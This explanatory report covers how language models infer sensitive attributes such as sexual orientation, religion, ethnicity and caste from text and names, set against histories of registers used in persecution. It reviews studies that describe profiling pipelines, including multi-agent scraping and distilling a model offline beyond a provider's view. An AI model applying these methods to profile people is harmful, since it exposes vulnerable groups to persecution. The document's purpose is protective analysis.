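# Preventing AI inference of sensitive attributes where disclosure enables persecution

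## What attribute inference is and when it endangers people

Attribute inference means using data about a person to derive another fact about them that they have not stated. People do it all the time (an accent suggests a home region), and advertisers have done it with customer data for decades. Large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large amounts of text to read and write language, can do it with ordinary prose. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested LLMs on real Reddit profiles, gives a simple example. Under a post about daily commutes, someone complains about a nasty intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the commenter in Melbourne because drivers there in particular use the hook turn (a right turn that starts from the far left of the road).

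Inferring that someone lives in Melbourne won't send them to prison. Inference becomes dangerous when it yields a sensitive attribute, which is a fact about a person, such as sexual orientation, ethnicity or religion, whose disclosure can expose them to serious harm. Which facts are sensitive depends on the place and the year. Niger had no law against homosexuality until 11 June 2026, though the stigma was heavy. Since then, same-sex acts have carried five to ten years in prison, as has officiating at, witnessing or organising a same-sex marriage, according to the Associated Press' *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026). In neighbouring Mali, courts handed down the first sentences under a similar new law in October 2026, giving two men a year in prison each. In the two weeks before, two other men suspected of being gay were murdered in the capital,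 Bamako, as Manoël-Florisse (2026) reports in *Mali*. Suspicion was enough to get them killed, whether or not it was correct.

### Disclosure, leakage, inference and re-identification

Suppose a gay man lives in a country with such a law and writes about films on a forum under a pseudonym. If he tells a friend that he is gay, that is disclosure, because he chose to share the fact. If he once told a nurse at a clinic and thieves copy the clinic's files, that is leakage, because a stored record has reached someone who should not have it. If a model predicts from his film posts that he is probably gay, although no post or file states this, that is inference. If someone works out who is behind the pseudonym, that is re-identification, which means linking a pseudonymous or anonymised record to a named person.

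In discussions of AI, inference is most often confused with leakage, since a model can do both. Leakage occurs when a model reproduces fragments of its training text, as it may do because it retains some of them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, discusses the case of *Lee Luda*, a ScatterLab chatbot that gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers in this way. Leakage and inference may feel the same to the person concerned. But a model can leak only what was in its training data, as Staab and colleagues point out, whereas it can draw inferences from any text it is given, including text written yesterday or taken from a private chat log. The two therefore need different remedies. Stripping every address out of the training data helps against leakage, but it doesn't stop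 a model from inferring where someone lives from their mention of a hook turn.

Re-identification and inference tend to reinforce each other. Staab and colleagues cite older research showing that location, gender and date of birth are together enough to single out about half of the US population. A model that infers some of these from a person's posts therefore narrows the search, and a public source such as a voter roll can supply the name. Anything else the posts imply, such as a mental illness, is then linked to that name.

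### Why silence is weak protection

A model can infer a sensitive attribute from material that the person published, or that a company or police force already holds lawfully, so nobody has to steal a file, guess a password or persuade a friend to talk. The model uses a proxy, which is an observable feature, such as a surname or a visited place, that correlates with the attribute.

Withholding the attribute itself does not help much either. The model learned about hook turns from thousands of people other than the commuter, who wrote about Melbourne's roads and said where they were. Weidinger and colleagues warned, when LLMs were still mostly a research subject, that a model may correctly infer a person's race, sexual orientation or religion "purely based on correlational data about other people", with no private information about that individual in its training data. They add that very little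 may suffice, such as the list of accounts someone follows on Twitter. One person's privacy therefore depends partly on what others disclose. If enough gay men in a city are open about their lives, a model can learn which bars, phrases and friendships go with being gay, and this can expose a man who told nobody and never consented.

To withhold the proxies too, he would have to know which details they are. The commuter presumably didn't know that a traffic manoeuvre revealed the city.

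Weidinger and colleagues classed this risk as "anticipated" and called for further analysis of how likely it was. Two years later, Staab and colleagues showed that the mechanism works on real people's writing. They tested eight attributes, including location, age, income and place of birth, but not sexual orientation or religion, so their result does not by itself establish how well a model guesses the attributes people are killed for. Building a detector for an attribute used to require a large set of people already labelled as having it, and such labels are hard to get when everyone with the attribute is hiding. An off-the-shelf LLM needs no such set. A well-travelled human reader could also have spotted the hook turn, but no police force can afford to have one read every forum in the country.

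The commuter might also have been a newcomer from Sydney, or someone who had just moved away. Inferences are probabilistic, so some will be wrong. Weidinger and colleagues saw harm in both correct and incorrect inferences, because when surveillance agencies or employers rely on such a system, it exposes the people it classifies correctly and subjects the people it misclassifies to the same treatment.

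### The five steps from data to harm

An inference about someone does no harm if it never leaves the computer. There are five steps between raw data and an arrest, and each gives defences something different to block.

1. Someone holds data about a person: writing, photographs, contacts, purchases, movements. A defence at this point has to prevent the holder from collecting or keeping the proxies. Deleting the field marked "religion" achieves little if surnames and addresses stay in the file.
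2. A model turns the data into a guess. It may be an LLM, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, or a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The defender must either spoil the clues or get the model to decline. One way to spoil them is adversarial anonymization, which means rewriting a text repeatedly until a model that tries to infer the author's attributes no longer succeeds. A model's declining to carry out a request is a refusal, and it binds only the model that refuses. An authority can try another.
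3. Someone ties the guess to a named person. Here a defence has to keep the pseudonym from leading to a name, and there is nothing left to defend if the data carried a name from the start, as bank and telephone records do.
4. Someone enters the names in a register, a maintained list of named people with attributes and usually addresses. A defence has to stop the compiling, or see to it that the list no longer exists when the wrong people come for it. EU law bears on this step and on the collection of data, through the extra protection it gives to special category data, the kinds of personal data that include religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation.
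5. An authority acts on the list: police make arrests, courts convict, officials deport. What a defence must remove at this stage is the power or the legal ground to act, which usually means a new statute or a victory in court.

Real cases do not always include every step. The killers in Bamako did not need a register, and private people can do a good deal of harm without any authority. A blackmailer needs only a name and a plausible guess about that person. The Human Dignity Trust, a legal charity that supports court challenges to these laws, notes that members of the public use them to threaten and extort people.

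### How good is a guess?

The damage a list does depends partly on the quality of the guesses behind it. Four measures describe that quality or set its limits. Suppose 300 of a town's 10,000 adults have some sensitive attribute, and a classifier flags 1,000 people.

- The base rate is the share of a population that has the attribute before anyone considers any evidence: 300 of 10,000, or 3%.
- Precision is the share of the people flagged who really have the attribute: if 200 of the 1,000 do, precision is 20%.
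- Recall is the share of the people with the attribute whom the classifier flags: 200 of 300, or about 67%.
- AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it: at 0.9 it orders 90 of 100 such pairs correctly, and 0.5 is guessing.

The same classifier can have an AUC of 0.9 and a precision of 20%. AUC compares one person who has the attribute with one who does not, so it doesn't depend on how common the attribute is. Precision does depend on this base rate, and it is what matters to someone wrongly named on the list.

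### Where the law punishes the attribute

The journalist Colin Stewart counted 65 countries where same-sex acts were illegal on 18 November 2026 (Stewart (2026), *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*). The federation ILGA World also counted 65 UN member states in its June update, *Pride Month*, and the total stayed the same when Niger later joined the list and Trinidad and Tobago left it. The Human Dignity Trust lists 66 countries, all of which criminalise sex between men and 42 of which also criminalise sex between women, but its undated page still includes Namibia, where the ban ended in 2024. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, put the figure at more than one country in three (UN News (2026), *LGBTIQ+ face mounting violence and discrimination, warns UN rights chief*).

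The figures for the death penalty diverge more. According to *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*, a report on the ILGA data by the Irish outlet GCN, seven UN member states prescribe death by law, and in five more it is legally uncertain whether the penalty applies. The Human Dignity Trust lists death as the maximum penalty in 12 countries, which matches the sum of those two groups. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), a study of how VLMs depict sexual orientation, gives six. It is safest to say that about seven states clearly prescribe death and that it is possible in about a dozen in total.

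The number of countries that criminalize same-sex relations fell from more than 90 at the start of the 2000s to a low of 63, before Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger passed new laws. Trinidad and Tobago shows how quickly a person's legal position can change. Its High Court found the ban unconstitutional in 2018, an appeal court partly reversed that in March 2025, and on 10 November 2026 the Privy Council in London, the country's final court of appeal, struck the ban down. According to Outright International's *Highest Appeal Court Strikes Down Trinidad and Tobago's Same-Sex Criminalization Laws*, the judges held that the provisions were new law, made in 1986, and so lacked the constitutional immunity that protects older colonial statutes. Someone who came out in 2019, with the law on their side, could not take it back in 2025. The data remains after the law changes, and a model can draw inferences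 from old posts at any later date.

A count of statutes is only a rough guide to danger because it gives enforced and unenforced laws equal weight. Trinidad and Tobago had not enforced its ban on gay sex in recent history, according to the Associated Press' *Privy Council rules gay sex not a crime in Trinidad and Tobago* (2026). Senegal doubled its maximum sentence to ten years, and ILGA World records a wave of arrests and violence afterward. Nearly all of these laws punish acts, while a model can at best infer an orientation, which doesn't prove that an act took place. But the Human Dignity Trust finds that the laws encourage police to arrest and charge people for their "real or perceived" orientation even when nobody can prove a forbidden act, so an inferred orientation is enough to put someone at risk.

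Blasphemy laws punish expression about religion, while apostasy laws punish leaving one. Blasphemy laws exist in 91 countries with 57% of the world's population, according to Humanists UK's *Most people worldwide live under blasphemy laws* (2025), which summarises an annual survey by Humanists International. Humanists International's own release, *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025), gives the number as "at least 89". Twelve countries have the death penalty for blasphemy or apostasy, and 60 more have prison sentences. *UNHRC Urged to End Death Penalty for Apostasy and Blasphemy* (2026) reports that a campaign group told the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026 that 11 countries had the death penalty.

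Attribute inference bears more directly on apostasy than on blasphemy. A blasphemy case starts with a statement, so the authorities mainly need re-identification to find out who made it. An apostate may have said nothing, but a change in reading, company or habits could still suggest a loss of faith. Few sources count apostasy laws separately, but the Pew Research Center found such laws in 22 countries in 2019.

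Ethnicity does not appear in tallies like these. The danger to ethnic groups has come far more often from registers and identity papers that showed officials, soldiers or militias who belonged to a group and where they lived than from laws that made membership a crime.

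## How registers and identity papers were used to find victims

Governments have mostly built population registers for ordinary purposes such as tax, schooling and pensions. Their use in killings came later, sometimes under a different regime. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases, six of them from the Holocaust, in which population data was used in a major human rights abuse or statisticians tried to collect more data when such misuse was highly likely.

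William Seltzer, a statistician, and Margo Anderson, a historian, sort data by how precisely it locates people. Macrodata are totals for a country or a large city, and they are of little use to a squad searching for victims. Mesodata are totals for small areas, such as a village or a city block, and a squad can act on them without names. Microdata are records of individuals, such as the entries in a register.

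### The Dutch population register

The Dutch built their population register in peacetime. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, head of the national statistics bureau, reported that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and open new possibilities for social research. The register's entries included religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor at the population registration office, had adapted the system to produce separate registers of Jews and Gypsies.

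Lentz identified Jews partly by making them report themselves. A decree of January 1941 ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to their municipality, and about 160,000 people did. Staying away was risky because officials could check the returns against the general register. Amsterdam's statisticians also drew a map of the city on which each dot represented ten Jews, an example of mesodata (data aggregated by small area).

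The occupiers also made everyone aged 15 and over carry an identity card, and Jews' cards had a large J. Officials used the register to find addresses for deportation summonses, and police used it to find people at home at night. The card exposed those who had left their registered address and were moving about. Seltzer and Anderson put the death rate of Dutch Jews at 73%, the highest in occupied western Europe, and judge that the Gypsies fared no better and perhaps worse.

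### The German censuses and the planned register of Jews

Although the Nazis controlled the German state, their data on Jews was incomplete. The census of June 1933, a few months after they took power, asked about religion, so it missed people who had converted from Judaism or left the Jewish community. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 classed these people as Jews because of their grandparents.

At a meeting in July 1937, with Adolf Eichmann present, the Gestapo and the SD (the intelligence service of the SS) discussed how to complete a register of Jews planned since 1935. They demanded that the next census include an extra card on which people would state the religion of all four grandparents, with prison for false answers. The census, held on 17 May 1939, counted 233,846 "full Jews" within Germany's borders of early 1938, of whom 213,930 belonged to the Jewish religion. A question about religion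 alone would have missed the other 20,000 or so. The census also counted nearly 85,000 people of partly Jewish ancestry. Officials derived each person's category by rule from facts about that person's grandparents, which the person had to supply under threat.

Households handed in the extra card in a sealed envelope that only the statistical office was supposed to open. Historians disagree about what happened to the cards next. Götz Aly argued that officials copied the ancestry data straight into police population registers, and Saul Friedländer described local police marking Jews' census cards with a J and sending copies of the lists to the SD. Jutta Wietog, who wrote a dissertation on the Nazi censuses, rejects this and suspects that the cards were confused with another card index that the state set up soon afterwards. By her account, the statistical office answered only individual queries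 until it finished processing the cards in March 1941, then sent them to local registration offices. From late 1941 they went on to the Reich Genealogical Office.

If Wietog is right, the census data could have contributed little to the deportation lists, though officials may still have checked them against residents' files. Residents' registration, civil registry and wage-tax files were easier sources. The census was the most elaborate data collection of the period, but it may have been among the less useful for finding people. In Vienna, the regime forced the Jewish community's own organisation to register Jews with names, birth dates and addresses in autumn 1939.

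### American census data and Japanese Americans

The 1940 US census recorded race for statistical purposes. The law barred anyone except sworn census employees from seeing individual returns and forbade using the information to the detriment of the person who gave it. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau published the first of a series of special tables on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave counts by census tract to the military. From late February one of its senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, worked in San Francisco on the removal of Japanese Americans, and the bureau supplied maps showing how many lived on each block.

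None of this included names, but Kenneth Prewitt, who later headed the bureau, explained in LAist's *Yes the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the tables showed officers on which blocks they would find the most Japanese Americans. The government interned about 120,000 people. The Army posted its removal orders district by district and most people reported as told, so it probably used the block counts more to plan the removal than to track people down. Names mattered for finding those who did not report, which officials called "mopping up".

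To get names from the US census, officials had to remove the legal protection for individual returns, a process Anderson and Seltzer trace in *Discussion*, a 2006 journal reply. In late 1939, after the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused the FBI, the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed opening the returns to investigators. The bureau's director, William Austin, opposed the plan, and the government dropped it, partly because it would have made people less willing to answer the 1940 census. Austin had to retire in early 1941, and his successor, J. C. Capt, began working for the same change within days of taking over. Capt's bill stalled in the House of Representatives, and an attempt to get an executive order failed. In February 1942 he arranged an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which passed in March. He had already told an advisory committee that if the defence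 authorities wanted names, "I would give them further means of checking individuals".

The Census Bureau denied for decades that it had released any names. In 2007 the two researchers found memos showing that in August 1943 it gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The list covered 79 people, HeraldNet reports. The bureau delivered it within seven days, which Seltzer took as a sign that such releases were routine. His suspicion is reasonable, but the records show no such release for Japanese Americans elsewhere. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947.

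### Ethnic identity cards in Rwanda

Belgium's colonial administration issued identity booklets in Rwanda from 1930, mainly to identify the holder and check tax payments, according to *Rwanda*, a summary of research by the historian Léon Saur. The label Hutu, Tutsi or Twa appeared on the fourth page among many other details. Rwandans found ways to change this label both before independence and long afterwards.

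In the 1950s people argued over whether to remove the ethnic label from Rwandan identity cards. *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?* (Piton, 2019), a history of the cards, quotes the Bahutu Manifesto of 1957, in which Hutu writers argued for keeping the label because without it nobody could establish statistically how far Tutsi monopolised positions. Activists elsewhere ask for ethnic statistics today on much the same grounds. The Tutsi king, Mutara Rudahigwa, wanted the label removed and pointed out that it rested only on what the holder declared. The label stayed, and after independence in 1962 the Hutu-led state used it to hold Tutsi to quotas in schools and jobs.

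A 1981 law required every Rwandan over sixteen to carry an identity card with an ethnic label under the photograph. Each local authority, or commune, kept a matching file on each person. Seltzer and Anderson describe monthly reports by ethnicity that were sent to the capital. When a friendly clerk entered "Hutu" for a Tutsi who had lost his card, the mayor fined the clerk 500 francs and issued a corrected card. President Juvénal Habyarimana announced that the ethnic label would be abolished, but the government never abolished it.

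Between April and July 1994, the killers murdered 800,000 to a million people in Rwanda. The government, the army and local officials organised the killing, so the killers needed no special access to records. In Gikondo, a district of the capital, Kigali, gendarmes with a list of names herded people into a church, collected the adults' identity cards and compared them with the list. Then militiamen came in with machetes and clubs. Guards also demanded cards at roadblocks, which were often only a few hundred metres apart. At one roadblock, the journalist Richard Dowden found the cards of a 20-year-old Hutu and a 39-year-old Tutsi, the second with a bloodstain across the photograph (Dowden, *Death and Identity in Rwanda*).

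Killers sometimes went by the ethnicity on a card even when it was false. One Tutsi woman had obtained a Hutu card in 1979. Killers led her to the edge of a pit four times, and each time the card saved her. But killers also distrusted cards. The extremist press had claimed for years that Tutsi were passing as Hutu on false cards, and during the genocide officials told the guards not to accept cards issued after 6 April. When killers doubted a card, they went by the person's looks or what the neighbours knew. Piton retells the case of Claudette, a young woman whose whole family had Hutu papers. When rumours spread in April 1994, a delegation travelled to her father's home region and learned that people there had known her grandfather as a Tutsi. The killers murdered her grandfather and her father.

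An employee at a hotel in Butare survived with an identity card he had altered, and he thought it had worked only because nobody in that town knew him. This suggests that the cards mattered most in cities, on roads and among refugees, wherever killers and victims were strangers. On the hills where families had lived side by side for generations, neighbours could identify victims without them.

### The pink lists

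Dutch Jews and Rwandan Tutsi appeared in official records because a state had asked everyone about their religion or ethnicity, but no census recorded whether men slept with men. Paragraph 175 of the German criminal code had made sex between men a crime since 1871, and police in Berlin and other cities kept card files, which came to be called pink lists, on men they suspected. They collected names from informers, from denunciations by neighbours and colleagues, and by watching bars and parks.

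The Nazis inherited these files, and in October 1934 the Gestapo told police forces across Germany to send in lists of such men. In 1935 the regime widened Paragraph 175 so that courts could convict without proof of a physical sexual act, and in 1936 it founded a central office to pool the data. Each arrest could add names, because detectives searched the man's letters and address book and pressed him to identify others. Police arrested about 100,000 men under the paragraph, courts convicted about half of them, and between 5,000 and 15,000 ended up in concentration camps.

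The lists are the closest historical precedent for attribute inference. A detective who wrote down a man's name because it was in another man's address book was using a proxy, as a model does when it infers an attribute from the accounts someone follows. Nobody measured the lists' precision, or could have, because an honest denial looks the same on paper as a frightened one. Labour limited the lists, because someone had to stand in the park, read the letters and conduct the interrogation. A man who was discreet and whose friends kept silent therefore had a fair chance of staying off them.

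Germany's defeat did not clear the men listed in police files on homosexuality. West Germany kept the Nazi version of Paragraph 175, the law against sex between men, until 1969, and its police continued to keep such files.

### Attempts at sabotage

By 1943 the Dutch resistance was forging identity cards on a large scale; one group alone produced some 80,000. A forged card could pass a street check, but an official could expose it by looking it up in the register. On 27 March 1943 a group that included the openly gay painter Willem Arondéus entered the Amsterdam civil registry in police uniforms, sedated the guards and set off explosives. The fire, and the water sympathetic firemen poured on the files, ruined about 15% of the registry's cards. The Germans executed twelve of the participants.

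The attack probably saved lives, but nobody knows how many. Deportation trains had been running for more than eight months by then, most of the cards survived, and an office in The Hague held copies of the identity-card records. British aircraft destroyed that office in April 1944, after most of the trains had left.

René Carmille, who ran the statistical service of Vichy France, has a reputation as a saboteur. Edwin Black, in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), credits him with stalling the tabulation of data on Jews and ensuring that his machines never punched the column that would have identified them. Carmille certainly worked for the resistance. He used his service to prepare a secret mobilisation of the French army, and he died in Dachau a year after the Germans arrested him in Lyon in February 1944. But Seltzer and Anderson, who draw on a French inquiry published in 1996, place him among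 the statisticians who exploited the political climate of the occupation to propose large new data collections, which put Jews at further risk. They attribute this to bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal more than to ideology. Both accounts could be true of him at different times, but there is much less evidence that he kept a usable list of Jews out of German hands than there is for his resistance work and death.

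The Paris police built a card index of Jews by hand from a compulsory registration in October 1940. For the round-up of July 1942, they drew about 27,000 cards from it. Many of those listed had fled after word leaked, but the police still caught about 13,000 people, some 4,000 of them children.

### How much did the registers matter?

The usual argument for the power of registers compares the death rates of Jews in three neighbouring countries. Seltzer and Anderson give rates of 73% for the Netherlands, 40% for Belgium and 25% for France, and neither Belgium nor France had as complete a population register as the Dutch. But both countries also registered Jews in late 1940, on German orders, so the comparison is between a better register and worse ones. The three countries also differed in many other ways.

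Historians usually begin with the type of occupation. The Netherlands had a German civilian administration in which the SS had great influence, while Belgium had a military administration with other priorities. France kept its own government at Vichy, which helped with the deportations but could also slow them, as it did for French citizens after church leaders protested in the summer of 1942. Escape was also harder from the Netherlands, which is flat and crowded and borders no neutral state. Jews in France could try to reach the unoccupied south, the mountains, Switzerland or Spain. Dutch networks for hiding people grew large only in 1943. That year the Germans also sent about 34,000 Jews from the Netherlands to Sobibor, where the guards killed nearly everyone on arrival. This raised the Dutch death rate independently of any register.

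Police cooperation made a difference even within one country. The Germans deported about two-thirds of the Jews in Antwerp, where the local police took part in the round-ups of August 1942, but little more than a third in Brussels, where the authorities were less helpful. Survival also varied widely between Dutch towns and provinces, and the sociologist Marnix Croes attributed much of this to how fiercely the local German security police hunted people in hiding. The Dutch register was national, so it cannot explain the differences between provinces, though it could have raised the death rate in all of them.

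A comparison within the Netherlands offers better evidence that the register contributed to the deaths. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, although they had fewer friends in the country and often spoke the language badly. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many of them avoided registration. Both groups lived under the same occupation regime and in the same landscape, unlike the populations in the three-country comparison. But the difference in death rates may have other causes. The refugees had already fled the Nazis once, so they had more reason to distrust a summons, whether or not they were on a list. German Jews also held many of the administrative posts in the transit camp at Westerbork, which delayed their own deportation.

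Black took the argument furthest in his book, claiming that punch-card machines from IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, greatly accelerated the identification of Jews. He explains the difference between the Dutch and French death rates largely by how well the machines worked in each country. Dehomag did process the German censuses, and Black shows convincingly that the company profited from the regime's demand for data. But many historians reject the further claim that tabulating a population enabled officials to find particular families. The Paris index was handwritten, the Jewish community in Vienna had to compile its own list, and if Wietog's dates are right, the ancestry cards of 1939 reached local offices only in 1941. Punch-card machines were very good at counting the Jews in a district, but officers making arrests needed names and addresses, which paper card files could provide.

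Registers are known to have helped persecutors in three ways. They supplied addresses, made false papers easier to expose, and let people identify victims they did not know, as at the Rwandan roadblocks. They also made it dangerous to ignore an order to report, though that is harder to document. Nobody knows how many victims in any of these cases would have survived without the registers. Seltzer and Anderson, who argue that the data mattered a great deal, wrote that the use of the register in Rwanda was established but that its role "has yet to be spelled out in detail". A register did not make any government decide to kill. A government that had decided could find other means, but these took more time and men, and the extra time could save someone in hiding.

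The same problem has since arisen with biometric records left behind in Afghanistan and with data on Rohingya refugees. The Rohingya are a minority in Myanmar, and Fortify Rights' *Genocide by Attrition* compares their identity papers with those used in the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide.

### When nobody has recorded the attribute

After the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register. This works against any persecutor who depends on a record of the attribute. Lentz depended on such records, as did the guards at the Rwandan roadblocks when they relied on identity cards. The Gestapo and the SD needed a new census question to find 20,000 people whom the previous question had missed.

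A persecutor who can infer a sensitive attribute no longer needs a register that records it. Refugees who stayed off the Dutch register would today also have to stay out of phone records and friends' photographs. The work of compiling the pink lists, the police lists of homosexual men, limited how many men they covered, but that limit would protect a discreet man far less today. Chinese authorities have already combined data in this way to single out Muslims in Xinjiang.

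Errors in a list inferred by a model may be harder for people to find and correct than errors in a census. Rwanda's identity cards were sometimes false, but most people knew what their own card said, and a few managed to change it. Someone whom a model has classified from film reviews and a surname may never learn that they are on the list, or why.

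## Inferring attributes from names and writing

A language model can guess facts about an author from almost anything in the text. Some cues come close to disclosure, as when a man mentions his husband. Others are cultural. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a post whose author complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, describes the mall as crowded "before Maghrib" and mentions paying 28 for karak (a spiced milk tea) and snacks. The roundabout and the mall suggest the Gulf, and the Industrial Area, the karak and its price narrow this down to Qatar. Dialect and choice of topic work in the same way.

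Such a guess can also be wrong. Everyone who lives in Qatar hears the call to prayer, and a Hindu engineer might use it to tell the time. Yet a model might well conclude from the post's mention of Maghrib, the Muslim prayer at sunset, that the author is Muslim.

A model can combine several weak cues into a fairly confident guess. The operator only has to paste in the person's texts and ask for, say, the three most likely values of each attribute.

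LLMs can infer attributes without labelled examples. Author profiling, an older branch of language research, needed a new set of them for each attribute, and few such sets existed. The main source was PAN, a yearly competition that mostly supplied tweets labelled with one to three attributes, usually gender and age.

The old method still works for attributes that people state freely. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, took more than a million Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type on the site. They used a small off-the-shelf model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then trained simple classifiers on these lists. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and reported each one's gain over always guessing the most common group. The average gain was about 0.25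 for gender and for being American, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality traits.

These averages make the method look better than it is, because the two researchers first searched for promising pairs of forum and trait and scaled up only those. Some comments also stated the trait outright, as in "I'm a single male". The researchers did not test race, religion or sexual orientation. Avoiding obviously risky subjects may not help much, since forums on feminism revealed surprisingly little about gender, while forums on money were among the most revealing overall.

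### GPT-4 on Reddit profiles

The founding experiment on LLM inference is the 2023 study by Staab and colleagues, the source of the hook-turn example. They drew 520 public Reddit profiles at random, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums where people were likely to mention something personal. The profiles had no labels, so the researchers read them and noted what they could establish about eight attributes: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. This took about 112 hours. They also rated how sure they were of each label and how hard it was to find.

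Nine models then received only the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%) and worst on income (63%). Larger models did better. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, reached 51% and the largest 66%. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers and took about a 240th of the time.

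The difficulty ratings suggest that GPT-4's advantage comes from already knowing facts that people would have to look up. Labels at level 4 of 5 often required a web search, for instance to find out where people drink a certain local drink, while level 3 required more reasoning. GPT-4 did better at level 4 (84%) than at level 3 (78%).

GPT-4's 85% accuracy measures how often it agreed with people who had read the same comments and could also see the forum names and use a search engine. If a newcomer from Sydney sounded like a Melbourne native and the human reader labelled them as one, the model was scored as correct for making the same mistake. The test also excluded attributes the readers could not work out. The 520 profiles had eight attributes each, or 4,160 in total, and the researchers kept only the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". The 85% figure therefore covers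 about a quarter of the attributes, and GPT-4's accuracy on the rest is unknown.

Newer models have long since replaced all nine that the researchers tested. The eight attributes they studied did not include sexual orientation, religion or ethnicity, so evidence on those has to come from other work, the best of which concerns names.

### Ethnicity, sect and caste from a name

In the United States, researchers who lack data on race usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), for instance to check whether a lender treats groups equally. BISG starts with census figures on the racial breakdown of people with each surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives. It multiplies each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area, then rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40%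 are white, and that a county has 0.1% of the country's Black population and 0.4% of its white population. The products are 0.06% and 0.16%, so the estimated chance that a resident with this surname is Black falls from 60% to 27%.

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) requires census tables that few countries outside the United States have. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) instead gave an LLM a name and a place and asked it to pick one group from a list. One test used 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four racial groups, who had reported their race when they registered. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap Google model, was right in 83.8% of cases, compared with 68.2% for BISG. Results in North Carolina were nearly the same.

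The paper's summary compares the best LLM result, 84.7%, with the 68.2%, but the two figures come from different samples. The 84.7% comes from 300 Florida records on which BISG scored 79.8%. Using four equal groups also favours the LLM, because BISG does well on white voters and badly on everyone else. The gap was narrower on a set of local officials who were about 65% white, with the LLM scoring 90.4% and BISG 84.5%.

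For a minority under threat, recall matters more than overall accuracy. Gemini identified 82% of the Black voters in the Florida sample, while BISG identified 49%. First names made much of the difference, since Gemini lost about eight points without them and only one without the county. BISG's error rate for Black voters in North Carolina also rose with neighbourhood income, from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest, as expected from the invented county above. Gemini's errors showed no clear trend with income, so living among the majority now protects people from identification much less than it used to.

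Outside the United States, results depend on how much names differ between groups. Lebanon's voter rolls record religious sect, and the file Dasanaike used is not online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. From names in Arabic script, Gemini identified the correct sect out of seven in 64.3% of 3,500 cases. It correctly identified 97% of the Armenian Orthodox and 86% of the Shia, but only 55% of the Druze and 12% of the Roman Catholics. In the Indian state of Bihar, where many surnames denote a caste, it placed 74% of landowners in the correct one of four caste categories. Its accuracy was 57% for village heads in Rajasthan, whose names lack consistent caste markers. It also assigned 129 of 130 members of parliament to the correct one of two disadvantaged categories, but these are public figures, and its training data may have included their categories.

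Dasanaike could compare only totals for several other countries. Gemini classified 1.0% of Armenian voters as Yezidis, a small religious minority, close to the census figure of 1.2%, while GPT-4o found none. In a sample of 500 to 1,000 names, 1.0% is ten people at most, and a correct total does not prove that the model identified the right people.

A government could buy a few thousand classifications from an American company and classify the rest of its voter roll offline, where no provider can see what it is doing. Dasanaike trained a small open model on 1,200 of Gemini's answers, and it scored 79.7% in Florida while running on consumer hardware. A somewhat larger model trained on 800 answers scored 65% on Lebanese sects, about ten points below Gemini on the same names.

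The question also allowed no answer outside the list, so every name was assigned to a group, even names that revealed little. *DAIQ* (2025), a test of whether models guess demographic attributes from neutral questions, treats declining to guess as the correct response, but someone compiling a register can leave out the option to decline.

### Agents that collect the text themselves

In the Reddit experiment, people had to gather the comments before a model could read them. An agent, a program in which an LLM plans and carries out a series of steps, can also gather them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four agents. A strategist decides what to do next, a retriever downloads the target's posts in batches of ten, an extractor notes personal details with a confidence score, and a summarizer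 removes duplicates and contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left.

Researchers ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each, and obtained about 86 attributes per person. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and agreed with every one that AutoProfiler had rated 4 or 5 for confidence, which was nearly all of them. But they had no independent facts about these users, so the result has the same weakness as the earlier labels. A better test used the tweets of 20 privacy researchers and 100 PhD students, and checked the inferences against their home pages and professional profiles. GPT-4's inferences were correct 88% to 90% of the time, and GPT-5's 90% to 91%. Profiling one Twitter user with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a person would need about an hour.

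Du and colleagues also compared AutoProfiler with the single prompt of the 2023 study, using 300 invented users with LLM-written comments. With the single prompt, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised accuracy by less than five percentage points on every attribute. AutoProfiler, which splits the work among agents, improved GPT-5's accuracy more, from 78% to 98% on occupation and from 82% to 93% on relationship status. How an operator organises the work can therefore matter more than using the newest model.

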